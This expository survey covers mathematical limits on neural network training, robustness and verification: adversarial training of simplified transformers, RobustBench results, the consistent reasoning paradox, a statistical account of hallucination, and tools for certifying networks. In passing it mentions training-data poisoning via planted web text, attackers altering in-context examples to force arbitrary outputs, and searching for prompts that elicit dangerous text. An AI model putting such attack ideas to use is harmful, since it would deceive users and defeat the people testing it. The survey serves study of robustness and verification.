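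Earlier work had shown only that this sum approaches its minimum as α shrinks. Wind and colleagues prove that ψ itself approaches a particular minimiser, with an error of at most

C₁·‖y‖·(αᵖ/‖y‖)^C₂,

where y is the vector of targets, p is the power in place of the square, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the training inputs. For p > 2, C₂ is 1. The choice of p makes a large difference. For a = (1, 1 + 2⁻¹⁰), an α of about 0.0003 is enough with cubes to make ψ₁ a hundredth of ψ₂, whereas squares needed about 10⁻¹⁰²⁵. But even with cubes, α must shrink in proportion to the difference between the coefficients, so no single α works for all data.

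An algorithm also cannot reliably choose α from inexact data, even though a suitable α exists for every input. For every K, there is a class of inputs whose breakdown epsilon for basis pursuit is 10⁻ᴷ. Suppose an algorithm could choose, for each input in this class, an α that guarantees a smaller error. It could then run ordinary gradient descent, using Wind and colleagues' formulas for a step size and running time that keep it as close to the flow as desired. This would solve basis pursuit with an error below the breakdown epsilon, which is impossible.

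For example, at the tie a = (1, 1), training gives (½, ½) for every α. If a₂ is very slightly larger, the only minimiser is close to (0, 1). But an algorithm that chooses α from finitely many digits of a can still choose the same α as at the tie, and training then ends near (½, ½).

This barrier applies to every algorithm, unlike the results on clusters, so replacing gradient descent would not remove it. But it concerns only reaching the minimiser. Near the tie, (½, ½) fits the data almost perfectly and is almost as stable against coordinatewise changes as the true minimiser, so it would serve nearly as well for someone who only needs a stable predictor.

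### Adversarial training of transformers

Adversarial training changes the cost function, so theorems about the standard cost function don't cover it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies adversarial training for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The network's prompt contains labelled examples of a new task, followed by an input to classify. The network must infer the task from these examples without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The adversary changes only the final input.

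In each task, an input with label y is y times a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, rotated in a random way that differs between tasks. Apart from the rotation, the best linear classifier for clean inputs has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Against perturbations of length up to r, smaller than ‖μ‖, the best classifier has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ satisfies

τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = r.

For instance, let the first coordinate have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, the second have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and r be 0.5. Then τ is about 0.96.

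| Classifier | Weights | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | (10, 1) | 8% | 98% |
| Best under attack | (0.10, 0.51) | 15% | 31% |

The clean classifier relies on the first coordinate, which is precise but easy to overwhelm.

Kumano proves that one fixed transformer can come close to the best robust error on every task in the family. The gap is of order 1/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. The transformer needs at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions where μ is nonzero, so at least two here. Adversarial training over many tasks finds such a transformer, and for a two-layer version Kumano proves that gradient flow also finds one. Standard training cannot find one, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

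The cause differs from that in the cluster data, where a robust network was as accurate on clean inputs as a fragile one, but gradient descent favoured the fragile one. Here, the most accurate classifier on clean inputs is not the most robust one, so standard training fails because it optimises for the wrong goal. Adversarial training corrects the goal, but the resulting network makes more errors on clean inputs.

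This positive result is for a very simplified transformer and setting. The attention is linear, all tasks are rotations of one another, and the examples in the prompt are clean. The last assumption matters because, as Kumano notes, Anwar and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker who can alter the examples in the prompt can make a transformer output an arbitrary value.

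## How far the theorems reach the models used in 2026

Kumano's theorem covers a transformer with simplified attention and a single family of tasks. The image classifiers, scientific models and chatbots that people used in 2026 are much more complicated, and a theorem applies to them only where they meet its assumptions. Four assumptions recur in the earlier results.

| Assumption | Image classifiers | Scientific models | Large language models |
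|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are real numbers | No, each colour value has 256 levels | Usually | No, inputs are tokens from a fixed list |
| An adversary chooses the training data | Rarely | Rarely | Only a small part |
| A fixed network meets a vast number of samples | No | No, data are often scarce | Many samples, but also very large networks |
| Answers must be nearly exact | No, the right class is enough | Often, to several digits | In arithmetic, code and proofs |

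The theorems on inexact data need pairs of inputs that differ by less than the precision to which the algorithm has read them. Classifiers and chatbots never receive such pairs, because two different eight-bit images differ by at least one level somewhere, and two different prompts by at least one token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding still happens inside the network, so if two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, adding the same numbers in a different order can change which one scores higher. This doesn't explain confident mistakes, since it only happens when the scores are close. Scientific models come closest to meeting the theorems' conditions because their inputs are measured quantities, as in networks that forecast sea ice or reconstruct scans. The results on image reconstruction and on Koopman operators concern tasks of this kind.

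In the computability theorems, the adversary chooses the whole training set to make a given algorithm fail. Real attackers can plant some text on web pages that language models are later trained on, but they mostly choose one input for a network that is already trained. A company can therefore infer little from the theorems about the one data set it has.

Theorem 2.2 of Bastounis and colleagues fixes the architecture first, whereas engineers choose it with the data in mind. For three layers of 1,000 neurons, the theorem applies only with at least 3 × 10¹³ samples, even without its large constant factor. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained one of the most robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 on only 500 million images. Their networks use SiLU, t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth alternative to ReLU that the theorem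 doesn't cover. A similar theorem probably holds for SiLU, since a fixed network of such functions can also change direction only a limited number of times along a line, but its numbers would be different.

### Finite models and the cost of checking them

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens can receive only finitely many different prompts, about 10^5,000,000. Its weights and intermediate values also have finitely many digits, so a computer can calculate the probability of every possible output for every prompt.

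Suppose a tester wants to know whether any prompt makes the model output a certain dangerous sentence with probability above one half. This is decidable, because an algorithm can run the model on every prompt in a finite list, but the search would take far too long. There are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, if weights have a fixed number of digits, as in the results on quantisation, an algorithm can find the best network for a given data set by trying every possible network, but that search would also take far too long.

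For language models, then, the barriers that still apply best are those about how much computation a task requires. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to decrypt a message. The correct answer exists and a long enough search would find it, but if the encryption is sound, no efficient system will.

This argument has two limits. First, running the model on every prompt shows what it outputs, not whether the output is true. Second, an agent that writes files and runs programs has no built-in limit on its memory. If its storage could grow forever, it could carry out any computation, and no algorithm could decide for every agent and task whether the agent ever takes a particular action. Real storage is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but the computation required is even less feasible than running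 the model on every prompt.

### How robust image classifiers are

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers trained to withstand attacks. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may usually change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range, about 3 percent, and on ImageNet by half as much.

The classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues labels 93.68 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 73.71 percent of attacked ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a network by Amini and colleagues as the most robust, with 75.28 percent, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's in first place. Either way, about a quarter of the images defeat the best classifier. On ImageNet, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts a network by Xu and colleagues first. Bunzel gives these averages for all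 186 listed networks:

| Benchmark | Largest change | Networks | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost to normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

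The last column compares each network's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a normally trained network of the same or a similar architecture. Theorem 2.2 predicts this kind of drop in accuracy for adversarial training of networks of a fixed size. But the same drop occurs in Kumano's two-coordinate example with no limit on network size, so we can't tell from the column which explanation is right.

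To find out whether larger networks would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect artificial images, their main formula is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off near 90 percent. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. No one should put much trust in the exact figure after so long an extrapolation, but a gain of a few points from ten times the computing power would already be expensive.

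The ceiling arises because the attack makes some images unrecognisable to people too. Three members of the team recognised, on average, about 64 percent of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. If people would recognise all the attacked images the network got right, human accuracy is also about 90 percent. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or, in 39 percent of these cases, produced a convincing picture of something else. These are not adversarial examples by Petersen and Zech's definition, which requires a human judge to put the original and attacked images in the same class. Excluding them raises the network's score to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent. Both human estimates rely on only three people from the same laboratory, and the attack targeted the network rather than people.

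In these experiments, larger networks and more data clearly helped. That fits the law of robustness, but also the simpler view that both improve almost any classifier.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Language models have no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. A more modest test is to ask several versions of the same easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 models and 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Three of the four vary the wording, objects or layout of the first, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

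The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4 percent.

Chance alone would produce a drop of about this size. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. The lower score still matters more to someone who wants to automate a task, but it doesn't show that models treat equivalent questions differently. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones.

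Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Counting mugs involves no near-tie between real numbers and no hard computation, so none of the theorems predicts that a network must fail at it.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

One theorem is about equivalent questions. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI as reasoning consistently if it always answers and, whenever it is right on one description of a problem, it is also right on every other description of it. For example, an AI that correctly says Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, should give the same answer when the question mentions John first.

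The main example is the problem with two unknowns, restated in medical terms. A patient receives two treatments with dose rates a₁ and a₂, and the task is to choose durations x₁ and x₂ that minimise x₁ + x₂ while a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1. The question may describe each rate by a computer program that outputs it to any requested accuracy. Many programs describe the same number, so each problem has many equivalent descriptions. The program's text is part of the question, so the AI can study it, which it could not do with the oracle in the earlier theorems.

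The first part of the paradox is that if each problem has only one permitted description, some AI answers them all correctly. In the two-unknown problem, the only difficult case is the tie a₁ = a₂ = 1. Since the tie now has a single description, the AI can store that description with a correct answer. For any other question, it computes digits until they determine which rate is larger.

The second part is that an AI that always answers, and accepts every description, must be wrong infinitely often. To see why, suppose that both rates in a question are supplied by a program containing a copy of the AI's own code. When someone requests the rates to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program runs the AI on this same question for n steps. (A standard trick lets a program refer to the text that contains it.) If the AI has not answered by then, the program outputs 1 for both rates. If the AI answered at step t, the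 program raises the second rate to 1 + 2⁻ᵗ if the answer relied mainly on the first treatment, and raises the first rate to that value otherwise. Every output is within 2⁻ⁿ of the final value, so the program describes two definite numbers, and the AI has picked the wrong treatment for them.

An AI can avoid all wrong answers if it is allowed to give up. It works for a set time, and if the digits computed so far show which rate is larger, it answers and presents those digits as a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know". With enough time it solves every problem except the tie, on which it always gives up. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is essential, because no program can say "I don't know" on exactly the descriptions of ties and answer all the others correctly. In terms of the Solvability Complexity Index, recognising the problems with a single solution belongs to Σ₁ but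 not to Δ₁.

They also conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. Suppose a randomised checker gave the right verdict on every answer with probability above 1/2. A program could then go through the possible sequences of coin tosses until one verdict had more than half of the probability, and it would never be wrong. No such program exists, so the checker can't exist either. This rules out a guarantee that covers every question, but a chatbot could still be right, and justifiably confident, on 95 percent of the questions that people ask.

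### Does the paradox reach chatbots?

The theorem assumes an AI that accepts questions of any length and always answers. Bastounis and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a person could scroll through a string 00…01 of any length and name its last digit, so an AI that matches people must also handle questions of any length. They add that limiting storage does not avoid the problem. An AI written in MATLAB fails on some question at most 3,300 characters longer than its own program, so anyone who can store the AI can store such a question.

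For a chatbot, however, the program includes the weights. A hundred billion weights of two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, while a million tokens of English text take up about four megabytes. The theorem's question is therefore about 50,000 times too long to fit in a million-token input. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to contain only the code that handles basic arithmetic, which is usually small. That works for software with a separate arithmetic module, but a neural network uses the same weights for arithmetic and much else, so nobody can simply cut out the relevant part.

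The paper also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solved one version of the treatment problem and failed on another. Those questions were short, and the theorem doesn't imply that every AI, or these three, had to fail on them. A chatbot that wrote a few lines of code to compare the two rates would probably have succeeded.

The appeal to human intelligence is even weaker, because no mathematician could answer every question whose numbers come from arbitrary programs. People are also not consistent reasoners in the theorem's sense, so an AI could match them without being a consistent reasoner itself. The practical advice still holds despite these objections, because a system that must always answer will sometimes have to guess.

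### Why proofs of famous theorems are no counterexample

Kelly and colleagues open their paper with AI's successes in mathematics, including formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. These successes do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because each settles one question, while the theorems concern a single algorithm that must answer every question in an infinite class.

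Mathematical research also has a structure that the paradox allows. A system searches for a proof, a checker confirms any proof it finds, and the system reports nothing if the search fails. Failed searches use computing time but produce no false theorems. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but people and machines can still find proofs of particular statements.

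### A statistical account of hallucination

Chatbots also state falsehoods about plain facts, which involve neither programs nor near-ties. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The result is called a base model. They compare two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. For the second task, half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A base model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then

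(rate of generated errors) ≥ 2 · (rate of misjudged items) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Both kinds of misjudgement lead to generated errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. If δ is small, the missing probability must lie on other rejected statements, nearly all of which are errors. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

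Birthdays show what this means for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing else in the text helps a model work out a stranger's date of birth, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a share s of N training examples are facts that appear only once, then with probability at least 99 percent

(rate of generated errors) ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For s = 0.2 and a billion examples, a well-calibrated base model is wrong at least 18.9 percent of the time on such questions. With ten thousand examples, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. The share of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Turing.

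An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had no prompts and no option to answer "I don't know"; the 2025 version adds both. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2023 framework a fact is whatever the source of the training text can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that is not in Wikipedia.

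Kalai and colleagues point out that language models don't have to hallucinate. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never does. Their bound applies to calibrated base models. Deployed chatbots go through further training, which made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and many can search the web. The theorem therefore explains where hallucinations come from but doesn't imply that a finished product must produce them.

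"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that these errors persist because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 90 percent likely to be right. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by training otherwise identical models under both marking schemes and counting their false statements.

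The statistical argument and the paradox have little in common beyond this advice. An AI that knew every birthday would still fail on the self-referring question, and even the best possible reasoner cannot deduce a birthday it has never seen. Neither account explains some other errors, such as DeepSeek-V3 answering 2 or 3 when asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets such counts right.

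### Telling an explanation from a resemblance

The letter-counting example suggests a general test for whether a theorem explains a failure. If a theorem shows that every algorithm fails on a class of problems, no change of method can remove the failure across that whole class. So if a failure goes away with a better model, more reasoning or a larger network, while the task and the information stay the same, the theorem was not its cause. By this test, most of the text errors in Humanity's First Exam only resemble the failures the theorems describe. The same is probably true of its visual errors, since people answer those questions easily.

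More demanding checks can link three kinds of failure to a theoretical explanation. If a reconstruction method misses a detail that barely changes the measurements, it fails for a reason that applies to every method, and anyone who knows the scanner's matrix can compute how much the detail changes the measurements. An error on a near-tie comes from inexact data if it disappears when the algorithm receives more digits and returns when the tie gets closer. The statistical account is right about base models if they err mainly on facts that appear once in their training text, and do so at about the predicted rate.

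Adversarial images are the hardest to classify. In their paper on classifiers, Bastounis and colleagues traced instability to a feature that predicts the label well but that a tiny change can erase. That mechanism may well operate in photographs, even though the theorem's sample sizes and distances are far from those used in practice. One could test this by removing suspected fragile features from the training images and retraining the same architecture. If the network becomes robust without losing accuracy, its size was not the obstacle. If only larger networks become robust, and the size they need grows with the number of images and their effective dimension, the result would support the law of robustness.

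## Checking one finished network

The impossibility theorems about training don't rule out proving that one finished network is stable. Its weights are finite strings of digits that a checker can read exactly, so inexact data are not an obstacle. For a feedforward ReLU network, an algorithm can always determine whether the network's answer stays the same for all inputs near a given one, but this can take a long time.

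### Two cases for every ReLU

Suppose a network puts an input x in class c. The property to prove is that it also puts x′ in class c whenever

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

A checker searches this box for a counterexample, an x′ for which some other class scores at least as high as c. If it shows that none exists, the network has a robustness certificate at x.

The search is possible because a ReLU has only two modes, active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the checker fixes a mode for every neuron, the network is linear on the part of the box where the neurons are in those modes. A linear program can then search that part for a counterexample.

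Take the small classifier B(x) = ρ(2x₁ − 0.5) − ρ(2x₁ − 1.5) from the beginning, the input (0.75, 0.01) and ε = 0.2. In this box x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.95, so the first neuron is always active. The second can be in either mode:

- **Inactive (x₁ ≤ 0.75):** The output is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.6.
- **Active (x₁ > 0.75):** The output is exactly 1.

Both values exceed the threshold of one half, so B is stable throughout the box. For the fragile classifier A(x) = ρ(100·x₂), the inactive case contains the counterexample (0.75, 0), where the output is 0.

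A network with n uncertain neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a checker might have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, and the problem is NP-hard because a logic puzzle can be turned into a network. Each input between 0 and 1 stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a condition such as "a or not-b or c", the neuron ρ(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For each variable, the expression a − ρ(2a − 1) is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 only if the puzzle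 has a solution, so a fast checker for networks would also solve the puzzle quickly.

### How the tools avoid most cases

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, first solves the linear equations, ignoring the ReLUs. It then repairs neurons whose outputs don't match their inputs, and splits a neuron into its two modes only when repairs are not enough. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that the equations often imply bounds that fix a neuron in one mode, as happened with B's first neuron.

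*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as an example of a general method. A branch-and-bound tool computes a quick, pessimistic bound on the scores in a region. If this bound rules out a counterexample, the tool discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. For B, a bound that treats the two neurons separately guarantees only an output of 0.2, but one split is enough to decide the question. If a tool has fixed ten of 300 neurons and the bound then rules out a counterexample, it has dealt with 2²⁹⁰ cases at once.

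The worst-case running time is still exponential, and some of the original ACAS Xu checks ran for days or never finished, but these checks are now routine. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The programs proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

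### What the tools can handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

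The 94 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the participants choose the problems by vote and a deliberately simple program solved 46 percent of them. A separate set of runs is more informative. In those runs, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and the networks were trained with methods meant to make proofs easier.

| Network and images | Largest change per value | Correct | Correct and proved stable | Undecided |
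|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Standard, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. In the first two rows, the undecided images could reverse the networks' ranking, so we can't tell which is more stable. At 8/255, the best classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues withstood attacks on 73.7 percent of images, about twice the proved figure in the third row, but its stability wasn't proved for any of them.

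Transformers are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this is weak evidence that ACT is better. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore not expose false proofs.

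Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar way to test a claim that no counterexample exists. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a robustness certificate from these tools could be wrong if the software has a bug or mishandles rounding errors.

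### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing avoids the case analysis by replacing the network with a different classifier. Let f be any classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input x. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f gives most often for the noisy inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f outputs class c with probability at least p > ½, then g keeps its answer c for every change to x of Euclidean length less than

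R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable is below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst possible f. Changing x by a vector of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by r. Among all classifiers that assign 99 percent of the original cloud to c, the one whose share assigned to c falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original cloud's centre, a distance of 1.16. If r is less than 1.16, more than half of the shifted cloud is still on the side assigned to c.

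The argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, where their smoothed classifiers were provably right on 49 percent of images for changes of length up to 0.5 and on 12 percent for changes up to 3. Later work uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains from training the classifier to handle the errors that denoising introduces.

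A radius of 1.16 is large if the change affects only a few pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it is enough to move one value from its minimum to its maximum. But a change of this size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input shifts each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

The guarantee is also partly statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one has to run f on many noisy copies and derive a lower bound. For example, if 688 copies all give the same class, one can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), practical methods use thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and usually keep the rate of false guarantees below 0.1 percent, which is still too high where security is critical. This matters most when an attacker can choose among many images, since a million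 guarantees at that rate could include a thousand false ones. *LipNeXt* instead presents billion-parameter networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, whose guarantees need no sampling.

Smoothing certifies the smoothed network g with a stated confidence. The original network f may still be fragile, so the guarantee does not apply if an operator runs f once on the clean input to save time.

### How many examples would prove a network correct?

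Most evaluations compare a network's outputs with the correct answers on a set of test inputs, without reading the weights or adding noise. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many such examples would prove that the network is right on every input. The examples must rule out every other function that a network of the same kind could compute.

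The first case is threshold circuits, simple networks whose neurons output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If such a circuit with at least two layers can compute a function of n bits, and the tested circuit may have one more gate than that, then the test needs all 2ⁿ possible inputs as examples.

The extra gate can detect one particular input and feed into the output with a weight large enough to override everything else, making the circuit wrong on that input alone. There are 2ⁿ such circuits, one for each input, and each test can expose only one of them. Ruling them all out therefore takes 2ⁿ tests, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64-bit inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same bound for a simplified transformer with one additional attention head and six additional coordinates in its internal representation.

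Even if a few errors are allowed, checking still takes exponentially many examples as long as the permitted number of wrong inputs grows only as a fixed power of n. It is much easier to show that the error rate is below a fixed limit. Three million random tests without a mistake give 95 percent confidence that the network is wrong on fewer than one input in a million. But an adversary needs only one error, and for 64-bit inputs this rate still allows about 18 trillion.

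The theorem doesn't address how often training produces a network with such an isolated flaw, and this might be rare. In the paper's experiments, some transformers trained to recognise correct binary additions passed extensive checks without an error and then failed on a larger test set, often on different inputs. The theorem also applies only to tests that treat the network as a black box. Someone who reads the weights might find the extra gate at once, and verification tools use those weights.

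### When a network runs again and again

Rice's theorem is often cited as a reason why nobody can verify AI systems. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. To prove this, suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, discards any output, and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly if P halts, so an algorithm that decided the property would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

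Rice's theorem applies only to programs with unbounded memory and running time. A feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations and stops, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Undecidability becomes relevant for systems that keep running. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe systems that simulate an arbitrary program and switch to a different goal if that program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether its goal will ever change. The paper concludes that complete certification in advance is impossible and that oversight must continue during operation. This conclusion is too strong for a particular system, which may well have a provable guarantee.

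A very small network is already enough to produce undecidability if its output becomes its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider ReLU networks N with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Starting from some point in a box, one applies N repeatedly and asks whether the state ever enters a given "bad" region. The difficulty depends on how many steps T count:

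| Number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | NP-complete |
| Up to T, with T written as a row of T strokes | NP-complete |
| Up to T, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

(NEXP is the counterpart of NP for exponentially long computations. In binary, a short input can specify an enormous T.)

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine. It stores the tape as a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, while those that start with 3 are at least 0.75. A ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, and the gap between these ranges lets such a function read the first bit. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves on to the next one. Most points in a box do not encode a tape,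 so the fourth coordinate records whether the network has read a forbidden digit. Runs with a forbidden digit don't count as reaching the bad region.

This construction requires exact arithmetic. A double-precision number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, and four such numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ possible states. A run on a real computer must therefore eventually repeat a state, which makes the question decidable in principle. The networks are also purpose-built and multiply small differences by 4 at every tape shift. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier for networks that never enlarge differences, but they leave both this and the case of trained networks open.

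### A drug controller that runs forever

One can sometimes prove that a particular system will always stay safe by finding an invariant, a condition that each step preserves. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

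The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the network gives. In the model used, each dose makes the concentration rise to a peak and then fall. Sirman and colleagues reduced the property to a condition on a single dose. For every current concentration c between 0 and C_safe,

c + (peak rise caused by the chosen dose) ≤ C_safe.

If doses are spaced at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak, the drug from earlier doses is already declining when the next one arrives. The new dose then can't push the total over the limit, and the same argument applies to each later dose.

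The work uses three programs. Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, checks whether the network meets the condition for all permitted patient values, which is possible because the peak rise is proportional to the dose. Rocq, which checks formal proofs line by line, verifies that the condition implies safety for any number of doses. Vehicle, a specification language, translates a single statement of the condition for both Marabou and Rocq.

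Some links in this chain have no proof. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, with no certificate to check. Nobody has proved Marabou free of errors, and a mistake in Vehicle's translation could also invalidate the conclusion. Marabou's handling of inequalities also forced a change to the requirement. Very close to the limit, the network only has to output a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof then treats that dose as zero.

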